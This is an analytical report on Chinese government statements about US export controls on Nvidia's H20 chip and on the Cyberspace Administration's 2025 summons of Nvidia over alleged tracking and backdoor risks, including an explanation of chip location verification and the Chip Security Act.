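# Chinese Foreign Ministry statements on the H20 chip and the alleged Nvidia backdoors, 2025

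## The H20 chip, the US rules on selling it, and who speaks for China

In 2025 two Chinese government bodies made different complaints about American AI chips. China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of politicising technology by restricting the chips that Chinese companies could buy. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, over alleged tracking and backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had made the H20 for the Chinese market.

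A backdoor is a hidden way past a product's normal security controls. A summons here is a regulatory talk (*yuetan* in Chinese) to which an authority calls a company to explain itself, and it is not a finding of guilt.

Both complaints make sense only in light of what the US government did between April and August 2025. It first restricted sales of the H20, then promised to allow them, then asked for a share of the revenue.

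### A chip cut to fit the rules

Export controls are government rules that ban sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, those controls have covered advanced AI chips bound for China.

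The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia has answered each tightening of the rules with a new chip that falls just under the limit. The October 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, in which it had slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the bureau restricted these chips too, partly by using total processing performance and performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores.

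The H20 is weak on the measures used in the 2023 rules but strong on others. A specification table published by Tom's Hardware lists a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second and a chip-to-chip link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the link speed of the A800 and H800.

Those two figures matter because the US government later based its restriction on them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from the memory beside it. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and for every piece the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory again, so a chip with fast memory produces answers quickly even if its calculating power is modest. Interconnect bandwidth is the maximum rate at which chips pass data to one another. Epoch AI explains that it has to be high so that chips training a model together do not spend too much time waiting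 for data.

Whether the H20 is a good chip therefore depends on the job. President Donald Trump called it "obsolete". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the sales stopped, conceded in April 2025 that the H20 was not particularly fast at training models. But it said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100, which US rules already barred from China, at inference, the work of running a finished model to serve users. The institute also pointed to an oddity in the rules. The bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type the H20 uses, when it was sold separately but not when it was attached to a chip.

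Chinese demand for the H20, then the most advanced chip Nvidia could sell in China, was heavy. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been increasing their orders as interest grew in low-cost models from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, an April 15 Reuters report by Nellis and Freifeld.

### Restriction, assurance and a 15% share

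On April 9, 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors that the company signed on April 15, gives the terms. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It also applied to other countries on a US list of arms-embargoed destinations, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places, wherever the chips themselves were going. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". (The Congressional Research Service's own table dates the H20 control to May; the filing, from the company that received the order, is the better authority.)

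Officials told Nvidia the reason was the risk that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. US rules had restricted chip sales for that purpose since 2022, and the Institute for Progress had just argued that Chinese buyers were already breaking them. Three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth some $16 billion. The institute calculated that to stay below the supercomputer threshold, they would have needed around 500 separate data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 chips. It thought this unlikely because AI companies gain a great deal by concentrating their chips. It also inferred from Tencent's published work that the company had probably trained a large model on an H20 cluster above the limit. This evidence is circumstantial, and the institute, which advocates restrictions, acknowledged that there might have been no breach. According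 to Nvidia, the US government cited a risk and did not accuse any named buyer.

The licence requirement was not formally a ban, but it stopped the trade because nobody knew how many licences the government would grant, if any. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. On May 28 Nvidia (2025) reported a lower final charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the rule took effect and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose roughly $8 billion more in H20 revenue in the following quarter.

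The reversal came late on Monday, July 14, when Nvidia published a blog post saying that it was applying to sell the H20 again (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia wrote that the US government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". This was Nvidia's account of a promise, and no licence yet existed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to trade talks, telling CNBC that the renewed sales were linked to an agreement with China on rare earth magnets. Much of the world's industry depends on Chinese suppliers for these magnets. The link to trade complicates the security argument made in April, because the US government had now traded away a control that it had justified by the danger of Chinese supercomputers.

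At a press conference on August 11, Trump confirmed that the US government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China. He had asked for 20%, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bargained him down. Trump recalled telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something" (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*). News outlets reported the same terms for the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, although Ruwitch noted that Trump did not mention AMD that day. Nvidia said only that it follows the rules the US government sets.

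Lawyers and politicians objected at once. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a separate statute bars the government from charging fees for export licences. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press (*‘We negotiated a little deal’*, 2025) that a 15% cut of sales was "about a standard a tax as it comes" and doubted that the arrangement would last. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, called it a misuse of export controls that undermined national security. The arrangement also makes the controls harder to defend to China and other countries as purely a security measure, because a company can pay to get past them.

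The Congressional Research Service described the August approval as one granted on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. But in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on August 27, finance chief Colette Kress told analysts that officials had expressed "an expectation" of 15% and had published no regulation to require it. The government had begun reviewing licences in late July, and some Chinese customers had received them, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them, so there was no revenue to share. Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter, though it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical issues" eased. Fortune (2025) reported that the company warned in a later filing that a demand for part of its revenue could bring litigation and higher costs.

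In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25% cut for the US government. This time the administration structured the payment as an import tariff on chips that enter the United States for a security review before going on to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legality of this arrangement as debatable too.

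When the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia on July 31, no H20s had been delivered under the new licences. But the Institute for Progress estimates that roughly a million H20s from earlier sales were already in China, so questions about the chip's security concerned working Chinese data centres as well as future orders.

### Three bodies with different powers

The Foreign Ministry conducts China's diplomacy and explains the government's position to the world. Its spokespeople in 2025 included Guo Jiakun and Lin Jian. The ministry can criticise an American export rule and raise it with American diplomats, but it does not license exports, inspect hardware or tell Chinese companies what to buy.

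China's Ministry of Commerce (the Commerce Ministry), which is separate from the US Commerce Department, handles trade negotiations and runs China's export controls. China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which Lutnick mentioned, and of metals such as gallium and germanium. The Congressional Research Service reads those restrictions as both pressure on the American controls and retaliation for them. The Commerce Ministry can also act against imports. In September 2025, it opened an investigation into whether American companies were selling certain analog chips in China at unfairly low prices.

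The Cyberspace Administration deals with how products affect networks and data inside China. It can call in suppliers and demand explanations and documents, as it did with Nvidia. Its complaint about the H20 depended on technical facts about the chip, not on the merits of US export policy. The Foreign Ministry's claim that the United States was politicising trade was a separate matter, and could be right even if the H20 contained no backdoor.

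Writers easily blur the distinction between these bodies. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 report says in its main text that "the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) raised security concerns about the H20, and it names the regulator in an appendix. This shorthand is defensible because all three bodies answer to the same leadership and may well coordinate, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the Foreign Ministry made the backdoor allegation or that the Cyberspace Administration's questions were a formal reply to Washington.

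### What a press conference transcript can prove

Most of the Foreign Ministry's statements about the H20 come from the regular press conferences it holds in Beijing on working days. When Chinese and foreign reporters ask questions, the spokesperson usually gives a position that officials have prepared beforehand or refers the reporter to another part of the government, often with the phrase "competent authorities". Such a referral neither endorses nor disowns what the other agency has done.

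The ministry then publishes a transcript, often the same day. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026) follows the standard form, with the name of the outlet, its question, the spokesperson's reply, and the time of posting (17:24). The first question came from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, which invited Mao to say more about an international inspection of chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China. Such a question lets the ministry make a point it wants to make, so it matters who asked. Some sessions begin with unprompted announcements. The ministry also lists separate "Spokesperson's Remarks" on its website, and issuing these is more deliberate than answering a reporter. Some are dated to weekends, when the ministry holds no regular press conference.

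A transcript is good evidence that the ministry took a position in public and was content to have it on record, but a subject missing from the transcript may still have come up. In 2012, after China expelled Melissa Chan, a correspondent for the broadcaster Al Jazeera, 14 of the 18 questions at one session concerned the expulsion. Fox News' *China ignores questions on expelled reporter* found that the official transcript contained only the other four. The spokesperson, Hong Lei, had answered the questions about Chan by repeating that journalists must obey Chinese rules, but the transcript omitted his answers too. An official at the ministry's news office told the Associated Press that she was unaware of any gaps.

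It happened again in July 2023, when Foreign Minister Qin Gang had not been seen in public for weeks. A reporter asked Mao Ning whether Qin was still foreign minister, and Mao suggested checking the ministry's website. The transcript of that session included no question about Qin, according to a Voice of America fact check that Foreign Policy circulated.

Both cases involved matters that embarrassed the Chinese government at home. A question about American chip controls would not embarrass it and lets the spokesperson criticise Washington, so the ministry has less reason to cut it. It would be more sensitive for a reporter to ask for proof of a backdoor, or to ask why Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of a chip that China had wanted the United States to release. If the backdoor allegation is missing from the transcripts, the ministry did not put it on its published record, but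 a reporter may still have asked a spokesperson about it. The best check is the reporting of journalists who attended, which is how the 14 missing questions of 2012 came to light.

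## What the Foreign Ministry said about the US restrictions

Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement for the H20 on April 15, 2025, and Lin Jian spoke for the Foreign Ministry on each of the next three days. None of the three transcripts contains a question about the chip. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on April 16, 2025* (2025), reporters asked about tariffs and a reported halt to deliveries of Boeing jets. The trade questions in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on April 17, 2025* (2025) were about Chinese-made drones in Britain, and those in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on April 18, 2025* (2025) were about American port fees. Transcripts can omit questions, but more likely reporters were focused on the tariff war.

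Lin used similar language in other disputes before he used it about chips. On April 17 he told British officials to "stop turning trade into political and security issues", and on April 18 he promised "necessary measures" in response to the port fees. Spokespeople reuse such phrases in many disputes, so readers can learn little from a single one. It is more useful to compare which phrases a spokesperson used on a given day and which he left out.

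### From Huawei's chips to the 15% share

Lin set out the ministry's case most fully on May 16. That week the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export controls. It had also warned of the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese AI models. The bureau issued the Huawei warning because the chips "were likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls", as quoted in Value the Markets' *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend advanced computer*.

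According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on May 16, 2025* (2025), Lin told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which had asked for a comment, that the United States overstretches the concept of national security and "abuses export controls and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the application of American law to conduct abroad. He said this broke market rules, destabilised supply chains and hurt Chinese businesses. He urged Washington to drop its "protectionist acts and unilateral bullying" and promised "firm measures" to defend China's right to development.

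The Commerce Ministry soon made that threat more specific. On May 19 it said the revised American text was still discriminatory in essence, Xinhua reported in *China urges US to cease discriminatory measures* (2025). China Daily quoted a ministry spokesperson warning that anyone who helped enforce the American measures risked breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company could therefore face American penalties for using Huawei's chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them.

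Two months later, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2025* (2025), Bloomberg asked about Nvidia's announcement that it would be able to sell the H20 again. Lin began, "Usually, we do not comment on business activities," although the US government had made the decision. He then restated China's opposition to "politicizing, instrumentalizing and weaponizing tech and trade issues" and to malicious attempts to "keep down China". He did not welcome the decision or ask for anything more.

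On August 7, Bloomberg and Reuters asked about two Chinese nationals whom American prosecutors had charged with illegally sending advanced Nvidia chips to China. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Remarks on August 7, 2025* (2025), the Chinese Foreign Ministry repeated its accusation of politicising trade and asked the United States to protect the lawful rights of Chinese nationals. Guo did not say whether the allegations were true.

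The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 11, 2025* (2025) contains two answers on chips. Reuters asked about a report that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal, because the controls seriously limited how well Huawei and others could develop their own AI chips. Lin referred the specifics to "competent authorities" and repeated the ministry's wording from July. Reuters and the BBC also asked about the 15% arrangement. Lin answered only that China "has made its position clear more than once" on American chip exports to China.

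The ministry called both August documents "Remarks", not press conferences, so the answers were probably written. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on May 30, 2025* (2025), the Chinese Foreign Ministry invited reporters to send questions by fax, email or WeChat over a holiday. If it did the same in August, reporters could not follow up, and the ministry chose to keep its answer on the 15% short.

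| 2025 | Subject of the question | Accusation | Harm to supply chains | Demand | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, Lin | US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips | Overstretching national security, abusing export controls, malicious suppression | Yes | Drop protectionism, stop suppressing Chinese tech companies | "Firm measures" |
| July 15, Lin | Return of H20 sales | Politicising and weaponising trade and technology, malicious blockade | Yes | None | None |
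| August 7, Guo | Criminal charges over Nvidia chips | As in July | No | Protect Chinese nationals' rights | None |
| August 11, Lin | High-bandwidth memory | As in July | Yes | None | None |
| August 11, Lin | The 15% arrangement | None beyond a reference to earlier statements | No | None | None |

Lin probably threatened measures in May because the Huawei guidance was a new restriction, whereas by July Washington was relaxing one. The two countries' 90-day trade truce does not explain why the threat disappeared after May, because Lin made it only days after the truce began.

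In these answers, the ministry did not accuse the United States of abusing export controls by restricting the H20. Lin made that accusation about guidance on Huawei's chips. The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction fits a rule that discourages companies around the world from using those chips much better than it fits a licence requirement on an American company's exports. The May question also mentioned American chips that train Chinese models, and Lin's August reference to China's earlier position could be read as covering everything the ministry had said. Even so, reporting that the ministry called the H20 restriction an abuse of export controls would misapply what Lin said about the Huawei guidance.

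### The Commerce Ministry on the H20 approval

The Commerce Ministry was more specific, publishing an answer about the H20 itself on July 18. *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), from the newsletter Pekingnology, translates the answer in full. The question cited American officials who had described the approval of H20 exports as part of the trade negotiations. They had also said that Huawei and others could already make equivalent chips, and that the United States did not want China to replace its imports completely.

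The ministry's spokesperson said that after talks in London, China had approved qualifying export applications for controlled goods, and that in early July the United States had "reciprocally lifted" the restrictions discussed there. Washington had now "taken the initiative" to announce the H20 sales, the spokesperson said. Pekingnology contrasts this with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark to Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." By the ministry's account, both sides had already carried out their bargain, and China did not owe anything in return for the chip.

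Each government had a motive for its version. Lutnick could present the approval as given in return for a concession, while the Commerce Ministry could avoid admitting that China would give something up for access to American chips. Lutnick gave Reuters no details, and the ministry quoted no text of the agreement.

The spokesperson then asked the United States to keep removing "unwarranted" restrictions and singled out the May guidance on Huawei's chips. He made no threats. The day before, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao had met Jensen Huang and said he hoped Nvidia would offer Chinese customers "high-quality and reliable products and services", as Xinhua reported in *China urges US to remove more trade restrictions following Nvidia chip nod* (2025). Two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia.

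### Is it politics or security?

The ministry claims both that the American security concern is groundless and that Washington uses its controls for commercial and diplomatic ends, and the two claims need different evidence.

The evidence for the first is weak. US officials justified the H20 requirement on security grounds, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Kapoor, 2025) describes the wider policy as resting on concern about military applications, and the US Commerce Department spoke in May of keeping AI technology "out of the hands of our adversaries". China could have argued, for example, that its military has no need of the H20 or that the threshold for a supercomputer makes no sense. The Foreign Ministry's spokespeople did not try to dispute the security reason in their 2025 answers. In May,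 Lin called the American measures groundless without discussing the reasons US officials gave for them.

The second claim is much stronger, and most of the support for it comes from Americans. Lutnick tied the H20 to magnets, and Trump took a share of the revenue. *Back to the Future*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, argues that the administration also meant its approval of H20 licences to keep Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself. If so, the approval was itself a move against a Chinese competitor. That would make it less odd that Lin responded to the concession on July 15 by complaining about attempts to keep China down.

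American politicians who wanted tighter controls also mixed their arguments. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Nvidia was supplying Chinese champions "at the expense of U.S. startups and small businesses" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China*, 2025). When Trump later allowed sales of the stronger H200, Senator Mark Warner's office called the administration's export policy "haphazard and transactional" (*Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, 2025).

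A government may lift a control in return for magnets or money because it values them more than it fears the remaining risk, so none of this proves that the danger was invented. But the bargaining gave the Foreign Ministry a good case, and the ministry hardly used it. The 15% arrangement was the clearest example yet of Washington politicising trade, but Lin said only one sentence about it. The ministry may have been cautious because the truce was due to expire the next day, and it may also have seen no advantage in attacking an arrangement that let the chips through.

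### China's own export controls

After reports that the United States had suspended sales of engines to the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused it of abusing export controls. On May 30, a Reuters reporter asked Lin whether China was not doing the same with rare earths, and what the difference was.

Lin replied that China's measures were "consistent with universal practices", "non-discriminatory and not targeted at any particular country". He said American controls politicised trade and were malicious attempts to suppress China. He repeated his defence of China's measures on June 5, when a reporter asked about the Japanese carmaker Suzuki, which had reportedly stopped making its main small cars because Chinese controls had delayed parts. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, a trade body, carried that reply in *China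 affirms rare-earth export controls align with international practices* (2025).

The Suzuki case gives Lin some support, since a rule that stops a factory in Japan is not aimed only at the United States. But other Chinese controls were aimed only at the United States. Eight weeks before Lin's reply, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) had added 16 American entities to China's export control list. It gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons (*The Spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce responded to a reporter's question*, MOFCOM, 2025), much the same reasons the US government gives. In June 2026 it restricted exports to ten more American entities. This time MOFCOM (2026) said openly that it was responding to an American list of alleged "Chinese military companies".

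China used even its rare earth rules as a bargaining tool, much as Washington did with the H20. In its July 18 statement, the Commerce Ministry linked China's approval of export applications to the lifting of American restrictions. That November, China suspended some controls on rare earths and other materials until November 10, 2026, according to a bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau. In the same few days, it suspended port fees on American ships to carry out an agreement reached in trade talks.

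Lin could have made a better argument by defending the rare earth controls as he had defended China's tariffs on April 16, when he called them "necessary countermeasures" in a war that the United States had started. That would have meant admitting that the controls had a target. Instead, he claimed they were neutral, which his government's conduct contradicts. This weakens China's standing to complain about the American controls, but it does not show that those controls are fair, because both governments could be using security rules as leverage.

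### The wording after the H20

The ministry responded even more mildly to the H200 decision. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2025* (2025), Bloomberg asked whether China would let companies buy the chip and whether Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed it. Guo said only that the ministry had noticed the reports and that China always favours "mutual benefit through cooperation". According to Kapoor, Trump had announced the sales after reaching an agreement with Xi, so attacking the decision would have been awkward for Beijing.

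China's language hardened again when Congress took up new restrictions. In April 2026, after a House committee approved the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) said it opposed the overstretching of national security and the abuse of export controls. The Foreign Ministry criticised the bill in May, on the morning Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*.

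In July 2026, US senators were preparing to add three bills to the annual defence bill: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, the last of which would require checks on where exported AI chips are. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes Liu Chang of the Chinese embassy in Washington, although the headline attributes the response to "Beijing". Liu told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The objections Chow quotes concern supply chains and market rules, not the location of chips.

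In two answers in November 2026, the ministry matched its language to the event. On November 11, Reuters asked about American lawmakers' calls for tighter limits on AI chips, and Guo said that China's position was consistent, according to Beijing Daily's *美官员呼吁收紧对中国获取先进AI芯片的限制，外交部回应* (2026). The next day, a reporter asked Mao Ning about reports that a Chinese university had bought H200 chips despite American controls. Mao said she was "not aware of the specific situation" but opposed "discriminatory lists" and the unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

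On November 13, Bloomberg asked Mao about efforts in Washington to stop Chinese companies from using American computing power abroad. She made no threat in her reply, saying that China had always opposed the abuse of export controls and that both countries should carry out what their leaders had agreed (孟, 2026, *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应*).

Three days later, those efforts led the US Commerce Department to begin requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk of illegal diversion to China. On November 17, Guo called this "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). He accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in China's trade with other countries, and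 he promised "necessary steps" in response. His statement followed the May 2025 pattern almost completely. As with the Huawei guidance, the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction had some basis, since the rule governed sales to companies in other countries. Guo's reported response did not address the alleged diversion.

At the same press conference, a reporter asked about a US investigation of a Singapore company suspected of illegally sending Nvidia chips to China. Guo said only that China's position was consistent (王 and 朱, 2026, *外交部回应美国政府调查涉英伟达芯片一事*). The ministry seems to reserve the threat for rules already issued and to respond more briefly to bills, investigations and politicians' remarks, but about a dozen answers are too few to establish that this is a policy.

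The Commerce Ministry commented on the new rule the same day, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It too accused the United States of abusing export controls, but said China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way". The two ministries use such similar language that a quotation credited only to "China" could come from either. The Commerce Ministry's warning carries more weight because it runs the export controls that China would be likely to use.

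On December 3, 2026, a reporter asked Mao about Jensen Huang's appearance at a hearing on Capitol Hill. She replied that she did not know the details but that China's position on American chip controls was consistent (黄, 2026, *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的*). That reply has become the ministry's default. It lets the spokesperson answer without giving a view of any particular chip or saying whether China still wants it.

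## The Cyberspace Administration's summons of Nvidia and the backdoor allegation

The Cyberspace Administration announced on its website that it had summoned Nvidia, according to CTV News's *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The agency wanted to know whether someone abroad could track or switch off the H20s that Chinese companies were running.

### The notice and the laws behind it

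Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's four-sentence notice in full. The regulator said that Nvidia's chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues", but not who had exposed them. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported advanced chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It then invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information protection, and required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials.

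English versions of the notice differ in how strongly they state the allegation. In *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the state news agency Xinhua softened the opening, writing that the chips "have been alleged to pose" risks. It also wrote that the tracking and shutdown technologies "have matured". In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the American security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted a news report in which the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking". He offered no technical verdict of his own. The claim in that report is stronger than Xinhua's, because a technology can be mature without being in a particular product.

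The regulator cited the three laws without identifying specific articles. Geopolitechs points to an article in each that lets officials summon a company when they discover significant security risks. The article in the Cybersecurity Law applies to network operators, and the one in the Personal Information Protection Law applies to companies that process personal data. Nvidia mainly supplies hardware to such companies, and the regulator did not explain how the articles applied to it. The article in the Data Security Law is broader and covers any "relevant organizations or individuals".

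The direct legal danger to Nvidia was small. The Cybersecurity Law set a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $70,000, for failing to fix security defects in a product. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The Cyberspace Administration opened one into Micron, an American memory-chip maker, on March 31, 2023 and announced on May 21 that Micron had failed. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other companies became wary of buying them. Chinese officials had not mentioned a review of Nvidia when they issued the summons, but Geopolitechs described one as likely if Washington kept pushing for location checks and Nvidia's answers did not satisfy the regulator.

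Two official documents from the preceding days help to explain the regulator's interest. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some foreign-made chips, devices or software might contain backdoors through which manufacturers could switch on cameras or collect data. The US government's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended using "new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips to keep them out of countries of concern. A Chinese official could reasonably read the word "existing" as an American admission that some chips already had such features.

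*For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) noted that the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. H20 sales were due to resume, so a regulator worried about security had reason to act before new shipments arrived. So did a government that wanted leverage or more customers for Huawei. The timing does not show which motive mattered more.

### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. The American proposals would use it to detect chips smuggled into forbidden countries. Most advocates favour a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. This method does not use satellite positioning, because the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

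Suppose that a server in Singapore receives a reply after 10 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The 10 milliseconds include the journey in both directions, so the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling one way:

5 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond = 1,000 kilometres

The chip is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server and cannot be in mainland China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly direct cable.

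A slow reply proves much less. If it took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, which includes southern China. It could also be in Singapore itself, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location. He expected officials to use it to separate chips very unlikely to have been smuggled from those that deserved an investigation.

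For this check, a chip has to answer a message and prove its identity, which it can do with a stored secret key. It does not have to accept commands or reveal the customer's work. Tao Burga, also of the Institute for Progress, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip".

Remote shutdown requires a different mechanism, one that stops the chip on an outside command or prevents it from starting without a valid licence. Stealing data would require yet another, which could read the chip's memory and send the contents out. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same distinction, noting that timing a signal requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

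Even with this distinction, China has reason to object to location checks. A Chinese data centre may not want to report its position to a server whose operator answers to American officials, even if the report contains nothing else. A check hidden in the chip without the customer's knowledge would also come close to being a backdoor, though one that the seller discloses is not.

### The Chip Security Act

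U.S. lawmakers had indeed called for tracking in two bills. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate on May 8, 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill a week later, as reported in Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Neither bill was law when the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia.

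Cotton's bill gave the US Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or had been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. This gives China's concern some basis, since the record would include hardware in other countries.

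The bill did not require remote shutdown. It ordered officials to spend up to a year assessing further measures, including ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to consider whether such measures might create new vulnerabilities. If the department approved any of them, it would have up to two more years to make them compulsory.

The bill's connection to the H20 was weaker than the notice implied. It applied to chips before export, so it would not have changed any H20 already in China. It covered the export-control categories for advanced AI chips, and since the H20 fell just below their limits, the bill might not have covered it. Its main purpose was to find chips that had reached places where they were not allowed, which would not include an H20 that a Chinese company had bought under an American licence.

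### Four claims and the evidence for them

The notice conflated four claims about tracking and remote shutdown: that engineers can build these functions, that American lawmakers want them, that Nvidia's chips have them, and that the H20s sold in China have them. The regulator also mentioned both functions in one phrase, although the evidence for each is different.

| Claim, as of July 2025 | Tracking | Remote shutdown |
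|---|---|---|
| Engineers can build it | Strong evidence | Possible, but harder |
| US lawmakers want it | Yes, in the Chip Security Act | One sponsor did; the bill ordered only a study |
| Nvidia's chips have it | Some of the necessary parts, but no public evidence of a working function | No public evidence |
| H20s sold in China contain it | No public evidence | No public evidence |

The closest public match for the regulator's unnamed experts is in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 5, 2025). Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters that tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent technical experts agreed. Reuters added that Google was already tracking the chips in its own data centres, according to two people who knew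 its operations.

That report supports the regulator's claim about tracking but not its claim about shutdown. Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. Reuters described this as technically more complex than location verification, and Foster was only then preparing to ask manufacturers, "How would you actually implement this?" If the Cyberspace Administration relied on this report, it presented a proposal that still needed design work as a mature technology.

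Even with the parts needed for tracking, Nvidia's chips would need a firmware update from the company before they could exchange messages with the servers, James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers. Firmware is the basic software that runs a device's hardware. Petrie thought the update would not be much work. Others have since demonstrated the idea on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The H20 is a modified H100, so a similar update could probably work on it too. These demonstrations do not establish that Nvidia had added anything to the chips it sold in China.

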